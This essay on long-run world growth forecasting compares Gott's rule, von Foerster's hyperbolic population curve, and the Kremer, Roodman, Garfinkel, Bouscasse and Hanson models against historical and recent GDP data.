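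Critics object to getting even this much from an age alone. *Against the Copernicans*, a 2007 Crooked Timber post, attacks the rule as an attempt to extract precise probabilities from very little data. The physicist Carlton Caves objects on more technical grounds. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, he complains that Gott ignores everything people know about a thing except its age. In a 2008 paper with the same main title, he argues that the assumption of a random moment yields no prediction once the age is known.

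Caves's objection seems right to me. Before we learn something's age, we can reasonably assume we are equally likely to find it at any stage of its life. Once we know its age, we also need some idea of how long such things usually last. A 90-year-old does not have a 50% chance of reaching 180, as Gott's rule would imply. The philosophers Monton and Kierland discuss a case more favourable to the rule, in which the only difference we know of between two geysers is that one has been active for minutes and the other for years. In that case, it is sensible to expect the older one to last longer. Economic growth falls between these cases, because we have no population of similar regimes to compare it with, but we know something about what makes economies grow.

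Like the earlier 27%, these figures cover slowdowns as well as accelerations. If the two were equally likely, which is only an assumption, the chance of acceleration would be 13% for the 1820 regime and 26% for the 1960 regime. The rule therefore cannot contradict the higher figures from counting doublings, which cover only accelerations.

### Falling growth over the last three doublings

The reader's objection to Christiano's post, that growth had fallen over the three doublings since 1965, quoted almost word for word from *The future of growth*, an essay by the writer Magnus Vinding (2020). Vinding also counts four doublings since 1955, with the same result. He calls such a reversal apparently unprecedented, apart from rare fluctuations.

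Current data support the main facts. Statistics Times, using World Bank figures, reports that world output rose 8.39-fold between 1960 and 2023, just over three doublings. These doublings took about 15, 22 and 24 years, which fits the end of Christiano's list well. Between 1965 and 2023, output doubled about 2.7 times, so Vinding's "three" is slightly high on these figures. But these figures compare countries at market exchange rates. At purchasing-power parity, which gives more weight to poorer countries, the latest doubling took 19 years in Roodman's data. This is faster than at market rates, but far from a halving of the doubling time.

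The fall in growth was less steady than a comparison of the start and end suggests. These rates come from the annual figures for total output in Worldometer's *Global Real GDP* and for output per person in FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for the World*, both of which reproduce World Bank data:

| Period | World output, growth a year | Output per person, growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1962–1970 | 5.2% | 3.1% |
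| 1970–1980 | 3.8% | 1.9% |
| 1980–1990 | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| 1990–2000 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2000–2010 | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| 2010–2019 | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| 2019–2023 | 2.3% | 1.5% |

Most of the decline had happened by the 1980s. Total output then grew at about 3% a year for nearly four decades, as growth per person slowly recovered and population growth fell. Growth in both total output and output per person weakened again after 2019, a period that includes the pandemic. The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2025) forecast average growth of 2.5% in the 2020s, the slowest of any decade since the 1960s. In January, the World Bank (2026) forecast growth of 2.6% in 2026 and 2.7% in 2027. Its June report still ranked the 2020s as the worst decade for growth since the 1960s, according to Fortune (2026).

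These forecasts are evidence against the earliest version of the future that Christiano sketched, in which output would double between 2025 and 2035, growing about 7% a year. But he offered the dates as an illustration and said he had little idea whether the acceleration would start in 2025, 2045 or 2075, so the recent figures are only weak evidence about the later dates.

The objection also stands whichever version of DeLong's series is used. Between the 1960s and the 1990s, growth fell from 5.9% a year to 4.1% in the version that adjusts for new goods, and from 5.2% to 3.3% in the version that does not.

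"Unprecedented" is harder to defend. On Christiano's list, each of the first six doublings was slower than the one three places later, and only the seventh, which ended in 1960, breaks the pattern. But these comparisons overlap, so they are much weaker evidence than six separate cases would be. The pattern also has an earlier exception if we extend the list backwards. The doubling that ended around 1500 BCE took about 910 years, and the third one after it took 1,000. Between them, the doubling time fell to 680 years and then rose again. The ancient figures are too rough for a difference of 90 years to mean much, and Vinding did allow for fluctuations. Even so, output in DeLong's table was no higher in 400 than in year 1, and it fell by about a fifth between 1100 and 1300, so a forecaster in 1300 could have made a good case that the fastest growth was over.

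A better argument for Vinding's view is that doublings now take much less time. The three that ended in 1765 took nearly 1,800 years, which gave people dozens of generations to develop new institutions and techniques. The last three took about 61 years. Major accelerations may need a certain number of years as well as a certain amount of growth, because people still take two decades to grow up and societies change slowly. If so, a modern doubling gives less opportunity for acceleration than an ancient one. Counting in doublings, as Christiano does, would then exaggerate the chance of acceleration this century, even though it describes the earlier record better than counting in years.

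Vinding thinks there is a "non-trivial" probability that peak growth has passed, but says the present decline could be temporary. He cites Robin Hanson, an economist who also counts in doublings and has predicted a new and much faster growth mode within about seven doublings of the industrial economy.

### How much the window decides

AI Impacts found it unclear whether a forecaster should give more weight to the long acceleration or to the recent stagnation. The calculations here suggest that this choice matters more than any refinement of the formula. Neither the year 0 nor 3400 BCE is an obviously wrong place to start the record. Starting in the year 0, shortly before the great burst of acceleration, produces estimates as high as 83%. Starting in 3400 BCE and treating the burst as one event lowers the estimate to 21%.

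I would give more weight to the lower half of this range, because the halvings probably shared causes and no halving occurred during the last three doublings. I would still put the probability of renewed acceleration well above the 5% that someone who firmly expects the future to resemble the recent past would allow, but well below the 90% that would justify confidence.

Someone with that prior may reasonably reply that only the period since 1960 is relevant, because population growth and the sources of new technology have changed so much. But that period contains only three comparisons, which are too few to justify a very low probability by themselves. After three failures, the rule of succession gives a 43% chance of at least one halving in the next three doublings, and almost all of that comes from the starting assumption that every rate was equally likely. Someone who wants to defend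 5% also needs a reason to think that the forces behind earlier accelerations have stopped working.

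## Fitting one curve to the whole record

Fitting a curve to all the data avoids the arbitrary threshold used in counting halvings. This usually means finding the values of $s$ and $B$ in the equation for hyperbolic growth that best match the record. The fitted curve gives a growth rate for any size of economy or population, and a date at which the size becomes infinite, such as von Foerster's date in November 2026.

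### The 1960 population curve

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, used 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They left out figures that seemed to be copies of one another, and fitted this curve, where $N$ is population and $t$ is the date:

$$N = \frac{1.79\times10^{11}}{(2026.87-t)^{0.99}}$$

World population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026. Each time the remaining years halve, population doubles. The scale effect is 1/0.99, or 1.01, so the growth rate rises almost exactly in proportion to population. The .87 in 2026.87 falls in the middle of November, which is where the date of Friday the 13th comes from.

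The curve fitted well, with a typical error of about 7%, and they gave the date a margin of 5.5 years either way. They also claimed that much older data pointed to a similar date. By their reckoning, Charlemagne could have calculated it to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30. Von Foerster did not take the infinity literally, according to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* (1960). The article was partly an argument for birth control, and called for roughly halving the birth rate.

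The next table compares the curve with actual population, using the series that Roodman compiled:

| Year | Curve, billions of people | Actual, billions of people |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| 2019 | 24.8 | 7.6 |

For three decades, the population was larger than the curve predicted. The cybernetician Stuart Umpleby lists two follow-up articles in *Science*, "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the curve did better than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and population fell behind it in about 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says the population was still ahead in 1994. The disagreement is minor because the curve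 was within about 2% of the population in Roodman's series in both years. The gap then grew quickly. The curve reaches 179 billion people a year before the predicted date, compared with about 8.3 billion people actually alive in 2026.

However, the curve had stopped matching the population growth rate well before 1993. To stay on the curve, population had to grow by 1.9% a year in 1975 and 3.0% in 1993. Actual growth peaked in 1968, fell below the required rate around 1975, and was only 1.5% by 1993. Population still matched the curve in 1993 because it had risen above the curve in the 1960s, and slower growth took years to close the gap. A forecaster who checked only the number of people would have noticed the failure about 18 years later than one who checked the growth rate. Similarly, a curve fitted to GWP can pass close to the latest level of output after the relationship behind it has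 broken down.

The acceleration ended because births fell. Roodman cites UN figures of 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s. This is close to the halving that von Foerster and his co-authors had called for, but it happened without the worldwide control mechanism they thought it would require. They could not have predicted the fall from their 2,000 years of data.

### Kremer's regression of growth on population

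Several later researchers fitted similar curves to population or GWP over time. Roodman notes that they did not describe their methods precisely and apparently produced no standard errors, the usual measure of how far an estimate could be off by chance. The exception was the economist Michael Kremer, in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993).

Kremer used population estimates that go back a million years. He assumed for most of his analysis that income per person stayed near subsistence, so that population could stand in for output. He then measured how growth in each interval depended on population at its start. This tests the claim behind hyperbolic growth more directly than a curve drawn through dates. The idea is easy to see in Roodman's population series, which relies on many of the same sources:

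| Period | Population at the start, millions | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 4 | 0.004% |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 50 | 0.12% |
| 1–1000 | 168 | 0.05% |
| 1500–1820 | 438 | 0.27% |
| 1820–1900 | 1,042 | 0.51% |
| 1900–1950 | 1,563 | 0.97% |
| 1950–1960 | 2,528 | 1.9% |
| 1980–1990 | 4,440 | 1.7% |
| 2010–2019 | 6,873 | 1.2% |

Population growth rose with population until 1960, except in the first millennium CE, and then fell. Using data up to 1960, Kremer estimated a scale effect of 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11. Another of his estimates was 1.03, close to von Foerster's. With a scale effect of 1.22 and the 1960s growth rate of 1.9%, population would have become infinite after about 43 years, shortly after 2000. So Kremer's estimate describes the era before births fell, and would have been a bad basis for a forecast in 1960.

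Kremer also checked whether the errors of his regression, meaning the gaps between actual growth and the growth his formula gave, looked like independent draws from a single distribution. They should look that way if the formula is right, and if the errors could take any form, any formula would fit any record. For example, if a fitted curve has population stop growing in 1950, every later observation will lie above the curve, each further than the last, which shows that the formula is wrong.

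Roodman finds a flaw in Kremer's method, which adds a separate random error to each interval of history even though a shock in one interval also affects later ones. If growth depends on population, an epidemic that kills a fifth of the population also lowers growth in the following decades. The errors for a century should therefore include more extreme outcomes than the errors for a decade.

### Adding random shocks to the equation

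Roodman adapted an equation from finance to deal with this problem:

$$dY = \left(s\,Y^{1+B}+\delta\,Y\right)dt+\sigma\,Y^{1+B/2}\,dW$$

The left side is the change in output, $Y$, over a very short time $dt$. In the first bracket, $s\,Y^{1+B}$ is hyperbolic growth, and $\delta$ allows for a steady loss, as when tools wear out or people forget techniques. In the last term, $dW$ is a random step up or down, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the steps. After each step, the new level of output goes back into the right side, so every shock alters all later growth.

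With $B = 0.55$, an epidemic that cut output by 20% would also cut the growth rate by about 12%, so output would fall further and further below its old path. Under exponential growth, it would stay 20% below. The time left until output reached infinity would become 13% longer, which is 130 years if 1,000 years remained. A chance gain in output would have the opposite effect. Roodman ran twenty simulated histories from 10,000 BCE, and output had gone to infinity by 3000 BCE in one of them but still had not by the year 5000 in others.

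A second advantage is that the equation can handle unevenly spaced data. The first two observations are 5,000 years apart, and the last two are nine years apart. Roodman also hoped that randomness would make infinite output a possibility rather than a certainty.

Roodman fitted the equation by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values of $s$, $B$, $\delta$ and $\sigma$ that make the data most probable, given that each observation starts from the one before. He tested this method and Kremer's on simulated histories in which he knew the true scale effect. The estimates from Kremer's method had a standard deviation of 0.14, and those from Roodman's had one of 0.05. This gain in precision is considerable, though his method was bound to do better because he generated the histories with his own equation.

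### What the estimates say

Roodman fitted the equation to four versions of the GWP series. Two start in 1 million BCE and two in 10,000 BCE. After 1950 he used either every year or roughly every tenth year, because annual data contain booms and slumps that cancel out within a few years. The equation has no way to represent such cycles, and he suspects that they push the estimate of $B$ too low. In this table, the last column is calculated from his estimates:

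| Data | Scale effect $B$ | Chance that output never becomes infinite, from the first observation | Median year of infinite output, from 2019 | Growth implied for 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.52 | 98% | 2060 | 4.9% |
| From 1 million BCE, ten-yearly after 1950 | 0.63 | 61% | 2041 | 8.5% |
| From 10,000 BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.43 | 15% | 2073 | 4.4% |
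| From 10,000 BCE, ten-yearly after 1950 | 0.55 | almost 0 | 2047 | 7.1% |

He mildly prefers the last version, which has 35 observations and avoids the period before people had language. Its scale effect is 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05, which rules out exponential growth if the equation is correct. The 95% range for the median year is 2031 to 2063, which is too narrow because the choice of data alone moves the median from 2041 to 2073.

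Starting from 2019 output, the preferred fit gives a chance of about 1 in $10^{69}$ that output never becomes infinite. The chance is so small because output is already about a million times the level below which losses would outweigh growth, so under the equation only an extremely long run of bad luck could bring it down. But this figure assumes that the equation is correct and will stay correct. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance that the equation no longer describes the economy, and expects output to stay finite in that case, the overall chance that output stays finite is essentially 20%.

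The third column of the table shows a problem with the very long series. With annual data, an economy that starts from the output of 1 million BCE has a 98% chance of never taking off. When Roodman simulated 99 such economies, only one took off. If the equation were right, our existence would be a fluke, though anyone able to ask why it happened must live in a history where it did. He thinks it more likely that the equation is incomplete. It has only one variable, so it cannot represent how population growth used to absorb gains in output and keep income near subsistence. It also uses the same parameter values before and after the development of language.

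### How much the results depend on the data

The early figures are largely conjecture, and Roodman gave the oldest ones a third of the weight of modern ones. To test how much errors in them might matter, he cut the earliest output figures by 63%, with smaller cuts for later dates. The scale effect fell from 0.55 to 0.49 and the median year moved from 2047 to 2050. When he instead multiplied the earliest figures by 2.7, the scale effect rose to 0.62 and the median year moved to 2043. These changes are small given the size of the revisions. But both tests move all the old figures in the same direction, so they do not show what would happen if the figures were too high for some centuries and too low for others, which could change the shape of the record.

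In another test he replaced his own series with DeLong's, which stops in 2000. For a fair comparison, he ended his own series there too. The scale effect was 0.60 with his data and 0.52 with DeLong's, and the median year of infinite output was 2031 with his data and 2022 with DeLong's.

The method projected infinite output in 2031 when fitted to data up to 2000, and in 2047 when fitted to data up to 2019. Adding 19 years of data therefore made the projected date 16 years later. If output had followed the fitted curve between 2000 and 2019, the date would have stayed about the same.

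Roodman's equation works less well for other series. For world population, the scale effect is 0.56, about half of Kremer's 1.03, and the median year of infinite population is 2175. For output per person in France, which he used to represent the frontier because of its long records, the scale effect is 0.95. But when he started the fitted equation from the French figure for 10,000 BCE, the median simulated economy reached infinity before 6600 BCE. The equation cannot reproduce thousands of years near subsistence followed by a steep rise. This failure matters for the dispute about the recent past because frontier output per person is the series whose steady growth people most often extend into the future.

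### Comparing the curve with recent growth

The estimates also imply a growth rate for the present, which is easy to check. The fit to the full annual series has $s = 0.000149$ and $B = 0.518$, with output in billions of dollars. Output in 2019 was about 73,600 billion, and the loss term is small enough to ignore, so growth should have been

$$0.000149\times 73{,}600^{0.518}\approx 0.049$$

or 4.9% a year. The time left until infinity, by the formula for hyperbolic growth, is

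$$\frac{1}{0.518\times0.049}\approx 39 \text{ years}$$

This gives 2058, very close to the median of 2060 that Roodman calculates with random shocks included.

Actual growth from 2000 to 2019 averaged about 3.7% a year. Part of the gap comes from comparing a single year with an average over a period when the economy was smaller. For the output of 2000, the same fit implies growth of only 3.5%, slightly less than actual growth of 3.8% a year over the next decade. The more serious discrepancy is that growth along the curve should have risen from 3.5% to 4.9% over those 19 years, but in Roodman's data it slipped to 3.6% a year between 2010 and 2019 and was 2.9% in the final year. His preferred fit does worse, implying 4.9% in 2000 and 7.1% in 2019.

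The date of infinite output is very sensitive to this gap. If we keep the scale effect of 0.518 but start from growth of 3.7%, output becomes infinite in 52 years, in about 2071. If we start from 2.9%, it does so in about 2086. Both calculations still assume that growth will begin to accelerate again immediately.

In Roodman's equation, expected growth depends only on current output, so slow growth in the past does not affect the growth it predicts for next year. The equation treats the last six decades of slow growth as bad luck, and simulations that start in 2019 begin with expected growth of 7.1%.

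The equation also implies much more year-to-year variation in growth than recent data show. At 2019's level of output, the preferred fit implies that a single year's growth would typically differ from its expected value by 10 percentage points. In Roodman's data, annual growth stayed between -0.7% and 7.3% from 1951 to 2019. He chose the form of the random term partly because it lets him solve the equation exactly, and he warns that it may misstate how random history has been. Here it makes the recent shortfall in growth look more ordinary than it is. With realistic year-to-year variation, 3.6% growth would be much harder to reconcile with an expected 6% or 7%.

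This resembles the state of von Foerster's curve in the 1980s, when population was still close to the predicted level but its growth rate was not. It does not prove that GWP will fall below its curve, as population did. Growth has fallen behind before and recovered, and a slow sixty years would not show up in a record with gaps of centuries. But the close fit over 12,000 years is not evidence that the equation holds now.

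### The Industrial Revolution and the years since 1960

On a suitable logarithmic scale, the Industrial Revolution looks like a small deviation from Roodman's fitted line. To test whether it was an ordinary fluctuation in a long acceleration, Roodman fitted the equation only to data up to 1700 and simulated many paths from 1700 to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was 741 billion dollars, higher than in about 95 percent of the simulations.

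He then repeated the exercise for other dates, each time using only earlier data. Output in 1870 was again above the 90th percentile, even though the equation now accounted for the fast growth before 1820. Output in 1913 was also above it. If the equation were right, the chance of three particular observations in a row all landing that high would be one in a thousand, and the chance of such a run anywhere among the 14 observations he tested would be about 1%. The four observations since 1990 were all low relative to the equation's predictions.

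These results count against the idea that one smooth process with random shocks generated the whole record. Roodman accepts this and concludes that 19th-century growth probably did break with the past. His formal tests also count against the model. If it were correct, an observation's percentile would not help predict the percentile of the next one. The model fails this test on all four versions of the data, and on the two with annual data it also fails a test of whether the percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 100.

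Still, the equation would have served a forecaster in 1700 better than the assumption that the recent past would continue. In Roodman's series, output grew by only 0.13% a year in the 17th century. Extending that rate gives an output of 462 billion dollars in 1820, less than two-thirds of the actual figure, and the forecaster would have seen nothing in the previous century to suggest much more. The fitted equation at least gave such an outcome about a 5% chance. Since 1960, however, someone who expected growth to stay the same would have made smaller errors than someone who followed the curve.

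### Why Roodman does not forecast an explosion in 2047

Roodman does not trust the dates. The equation predicts infinite output, which is impossible, and it fails some of his own tests. It also assumes that people reinvest the same share of output under all conditions. That assumption may matter little while growth is steady, but people would surely change how much they reinvest if output were doubling every year or natural resources were running out.

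He thinks the fit provides information about how stable the economy is. When growth rises with size, a small lead or setback grows over time instead of fading away. He illustrates this with two simulated economies in which technology, capital, population and skills all depend on reinvested output. Both start with the same population, but the first has 0.03117 units of everything else and the second has 0.03107, about 0.3% less. The first economy barely changes for a long time and then grows explosively around 1800, a date he got by adjusting the starting values. The second declines.

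Roodman concludes from this that the range of possible futures is wider than conventional growth theory or the last two centuries would suggest. He writes that if the long pattern continues, "some sort of economic explosion will take place again", most plausibly through artificial intelligence. He also takes the possibility of collapse seriously, and says he does not know whether most technological progress is still to come.

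The historical data support the possibility of explosion much more strongly than the possibility of collapse. Every version of Roodman's GWP series gives a positive scale effect, between 0.43 and 0.63, which makes explosion possible. Starting from 2019 output, the chance of avoiding an explosion, through either collapse or stagnation, is practically zero in all four fits. The possibility of collapse comes from his simulation with depletable natural resources. He chose the numbers in that simulation himself and hopes that it is unrealistic. Any estimate of the probability of collapse this century therefore has to come from evidence about particular dangers, such as the pandemics, nuclear winter and climate change that he lists.

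## Testing the ancient data and the rival descriptions

Roodman's fits rely on estimates of ancient populations, which nobody counted. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel asked whether such estimates can show how growth behaved before the Industrial Revolution. He found very little support for the hypothesis that, from the start of farming until the 20th century, the growth rate of total output tended to rise in proportion to the size of the world economy. Growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he concluded that a one-off transition fits the evidence at least as well as a long hyperbolic trend.

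### Where the ancient figures come from

As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE all go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. Other researchers then reused Kremer's numbers. Hanson (1998) explains in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* that DeLong followed Kremer in taking his figures since 10,000 BCE from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). Hanson built his own series on DeLong's. Agreement between two of these series about the ancient world may therefore only reflect a shared guess. This weakens one of Roodman's checks, in which he replaced his data with DeLong's and got a similar scale effect.

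McEvedy and Jones were open about the problem. In a passage Roodman quotes, they say they had not simply pulled their numbers out of the sky, then add "Well, not often." Guinnane, in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, calls their figures for most countries before 1500 little more than guesses, and notes that they often inferred a country's population from their view of its economy. An economist who uses those estimates to measure economic growth is therefore partly measuring what McEvedy and Jones already believed about the economy.

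The errors in the ancient data could be large. Modern estimates of the Aboriginal population of Australia in 1788 range from 300,000 to 1.5 million, and estimates for the Americas before 1492 differ by at least as much. Even in the 1970s, according to Garfinkel, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%.

### One figure that decides whether growth sped up

Christiano replied that growth must have accelerated before 1700 even if the data are poor. Suppose that output grew five-fold between the year 1 and 1700. If it had grown at the same rate over the previous 10,000 years, it would have increased by a factor of

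$$5^{10{,}000/1{,}700}\approx 13{,}000$$

In Roodman's series, world population rose only 42-fold over those 10,000 years, from 4 million to 168 million. A 13,000-fold rise to 168 million would require a starting world population of about 13,000, which is far too few.

But Christiano concedes that this argument depends heavily on the figure for the year 1. If output only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives 100-fold growth over the previous 10,000 years, which is much more plausible. Roodman's series has 168 million people in the year 1 and 438 million in 1500. If there were actually 237 million people in the year 1, population grew at the same average rate before and after that date. An undercount of only about 30% would therefore remove the acceleration completely, and Christiano agrees that the real errors could easily be larger. Roodman's tests could not detect such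 an error because they moved all the early figures together.

The figure for the year 1 could just as easily be too high, in which case growth accelerated more than the standard series implies. Christiano therefore stops counting the unreliable data as evidence for acceleration and returns to what he would have believed without it.

### Garfinkel's regression

Garfinkel also took the population figures at face value and measured how strongly growth depended on population before the Industrial Revolution. He fitted the equation

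$$\frac{1}{P}\frac{dP}{dt}=a\,P^{b}$$

where $P$ is population and $b$ plays the same role as the scale effect $B$. With data from 10,000 BCE to 1700, the confidence interval for $b$ ran from roughly -0.2 to 0.5. It includes zero, which means exponential growth, and excludes the value of 1 that Kremer had made famous.

The interval from Garfinkel's regression is too wide to settle much. It allows both $b = 0.5$ and $b = -0.2$. World population rose about a hundred-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1500, which would have made the growth rate ten times as high if $b = 0.5$ but cut it by 60% if $b = -0.2$.

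The result also depends on how much weight each observation gets. The intervals between dates are very uneven, so it is reasonable to give long ones more weight. When Garfinkel did this, $b$ was significantly above zero for most of the record, mainly because of the very slow growth between 10,000 and 5000 BCE. Without that observation, $b$ was again indistinguishable from zero until about the Industrial Revolution.

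Roodman objected that Garfinkel had concentrated on whether $B$ equals 1, when the important question is whether it is above 0. Roodman's own estimate of 0.55 would count as a rejection of $B = 1$ and still imply an explosion. Garfinkel called this criticism "completely valid". He had begun by testing $B = 1$ and had changed only parts of the essay. He also accepted that he should have specified what result would support the hypothesis, and proposed as the criterion that $b$ not be significantly below 0.5 in data from 5000 BCE to 1700.

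Christiano also disliked the regression because growth rates over short intervals are very noisy. He preferred to compare average growth between a few widely spaced dates. Garfinkel replied that one unusually fast millennium might also be noise, and that a regression at least allows for this.

Garfinkel makes a stronger case that a fit to the whole record cannot settle the dispute. Suppose population did not grow before 1700 and then grew at a steady 2%. A regression on the complete series would still give a $b$ well above zero, because growth was faster when population was larger. Only the data from before the transition can distinguish a long acceleration from a single step, and those data are widely distrusted.

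### Archaeological and Chinese records

Archaeologists also use radiocarbon dating to estimate ancient populations. They date human remains, charcoal and similar finds from a region, count how many come from each period, and treat more finds as a sign of more people. They adjust the counts because older material is more likely to have disappeared.

Most of the graphs Garfinkel examined show a sharp spike in population, often followed by stagnation or decline. The archaeologists tend to attribute the spikes to the start of intensive farming in the region. Over the few thousand years around a spike, population grew about as fast as it did between the years 1 and 1500, according to the standard figures. If these rates are right, growth in the medieval world was not clearly faster than in the fastest-growing ancient periods, which is weak evidence against steady acceleration. For this comparison,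 Garfinkel relied on published graphs and summary statistics and did no statistical analysis of his own.

Christiano thought that random shocks to a continuous process would produce similar graphs. The spikes come at different dates in different places, and a curve with a break will fit almost any noisy series if the researcher can choose where to put the break. He also doubted that the number of finds tracks the number of people when people are changing how they live and what they make. Garfinkel was unsure whether archaeologists define "intensive" farming independently of the population growth it supposedly caused. He thought there was about a one-in-three chance that radiocarbon data cannot help at all in choosing between the two views. Roodman liked this part of the essay best, and found it plausible that farming had brought distinct accelerations in different regions.

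Genetic evidence is even less useful. Geneticists estimate effective population size, which depends on genetic diversity and can fall while the number of people rises, for example when one group wipes out another and takes its land. Garfinkel accepted this point after a commenter raised it. The same problem may affect Hanson's earliest figure, about 10,000 people two million years ago, which comes from genetic research.

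China has the longest detailed written record, and Christiano thought its population series was the only one that could be informative by itself. He considered it compatible with continuous acceleration when averaged over long periods. But the record also contains early bursts of growth. McEvedy and Jones estimate that China's population doubled between 1000 and 1200, growing 0.35% a year, which is faster than later estimates of world population growth between 1500 and 1820.

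China's population more than doubled again in the 18th century, and Christiano thought this looked like an economy close to its own industrial revolution. Garfinkel attributed the growth to the arrival of maize and potatoes from the Americas, which farmers could plant on land unsuited to rice or wheat. According to estimates in *The Economic History of China*, income per person fell by about a quarter between 1600 and 1840, and the industrial sector shrank by half. Christiano accepted that the fast growth seemed to be a blip. This is evidence against using population alone to measure technical progress, as long-run series mostly do for the period before 1800.

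### When productivity growth began in England

England has much better records than most premodern economies. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, used them to estimate productivity from 1250 to 1870, a period that covers the supposed transition. The simplest version of their method uses the equation

$$w_t=\phi+a_t-\alpha\,l_t$$

where $w$ is the logarithm of real wages, $l$ that of the workforce and $a$ that of productivity, while $\phi$ is a constant. With a fixed amount of land, each additional worker adds less than the one before, so wages fall as population rises. The number $\alpha$ measures how fast they fall. The Black Death killed a large share of the population for reasons unrelated to wages, so the change in wages that followed gives an estimate of $\alpha$. Any further change in wages that population cannot explain must then come from productivity.

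Between 1300 and 1450, repeated plagues halved England's population and real wages rose substantially. Population then recovered and wages fell. By 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, which could not have happened if productivity had risen much in between. After that, wages and population began to rise together.

Bouscasse and his co-authors estimate that productivity growth was zero until about 1600, then 2% per decade until 1800, and 5% per decade between 1810 and 1860. The starting date has varied less between drafts than the rates have. The abstract of a 2021 draft, which Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021) reproduces, gives growth of 4% per decade from 1600 to 1810, followed by a rapid acceleration. Another draft of *When Did Growth Begin?* gives 3% until 1760 and 6% afterwards.

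Three centuries of no growth followed by a clear start look more like a transition than a long acceleration. But the economists note that the slow growth implied by Kremer's data for 1200 to 1500 is also within the uncertainty of their estimates. If wages stay constant, productivity in this equation grows $\alpha$ times as fast as population. World population grew by about 0.06% a year between the year 1 and 1500, so productivity growth would have been well under 1% per decade, which is hard to distinguish from zero during a period of plagues. Data from a single country are also weak evidence about the world total, because growth can begin in one place while the world average barely changes.

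Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of England's faster output growth during the Industrial Revolution to the falling importance of land. Steam power let people get energy from coal instead of from crops, animals and wood, all of which need land. When they leave land's declining importance out of their model, they find a much larger jump in productivity in 1810. So the relationship between population, land and output was changing, which is hard to reconcile with one equation whose parameters stay the same for 12,000 years.

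Even for England, though, where records are good, experts have disagreed widely about past productivity. Bouscasse and his co-authors find that it was 95% higher in 1850 than in 1500. In an earlier series by the economic historian Gregory Clark, it was no higher in the mid-19th century than in the 15th. Given this disagreement, there is little reason to expect the world figures for 3000 BCE to show whether growth was slowly accelerating.

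### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson accepts that growth accelerated several times, but describes the record as a few long periods of steady exponential growth, which he calls growth modes, each much faster than the one before.

To illustrate the idea with two sectors, suppose that most of the economy doubles every 900 years, and that a new sector making up 1% of it doubles every 15. At first, the new sector raises overall growth only from 0.08% a year to 0.12%, too small a change to detect in any historical record. After about a century, the new sector makes up half the economy and overall growth is about 2.4% a year, although neither sector's growth rate has changed.

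Hanson first added together four such exponential curves and chose their levels and growth rates to match world output since two million BCE. The average error was 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But one of the four curves, with a doubling time of 58 years, had no obvious historical meaning and seemed to be there only to make the Industrial Revolution gradual enough to fit the data.

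He therefore replaced the sum with a formula that lets the speed of each changeover vary. If $x$ is the output of the old mode and $y$ that of the new one, total output is

$$\left(x^{a}+y^{a}\right)^{1/a}$$

With $a = 1$ this is the ordinary sum. A larger $a$ makes the changeover sharper, and an $a$ close to zero makes it very slow. Hanson estimated $a$ at 2.4 for the switch from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the switch from farming to industry. He suggests that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, while farming and industry helped each other. This version needs only three modes and fits slightly better, with an average error of 1.7%.

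| Mode | Sum of four curves: doubling time and start | Three modes: doubling time and start |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years, from 2 million BCE | 224,000 years, from 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 years, from 4700 BCE | 909 years, from 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years, from 1730 | |
| Industry | 15 years, from 1903 | 6.3 years, from 2020 |

A mode starts when it becomes the largest part of the economy. In Hanson's preferred three-mode version, the industrial mode did not start until 2020, and growth should keep rising until output doubles every 6.3 years, or grows about 11.6% a year. So this version predicts substantial acceleration even if no new mode arrives.

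Growth has not so far accelerated as Hanson's formula implies. The formula has growth rising from 5.1% a year in 2000 to 5.7% in 2020. Actual growth over that period was about 3.7% a year in Roodman's data, or 4.4% with DeLong's allowance for new kinds of goods, which Hanson's series includes. The formula overpredicts growth, though by less than Roodman's preferred curve does.

Hanson also checked what his models would have predicted from data up to 1900. The sum of four curves predicted a 35-fold rise in output over the 20th century, close to the actual 37-fold rise. His preferred version predicted only a 22-fold rise, because it put the changeover to industry in 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that the method estimates growth rates better than it estimates the dates of changeovers.

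### The next mode

To forecast another growth mode, Hanson assumed that growth would speed up about as much as it had in earlier transitions, and after a similar amount of economic expansion. In his preferred version, each mode's doubling time was about 150 to 240 times shorter than the previous mode's. Starting from a doubling time of 6.3 years, the new mode's would be 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow about 67-million-fold in a year.

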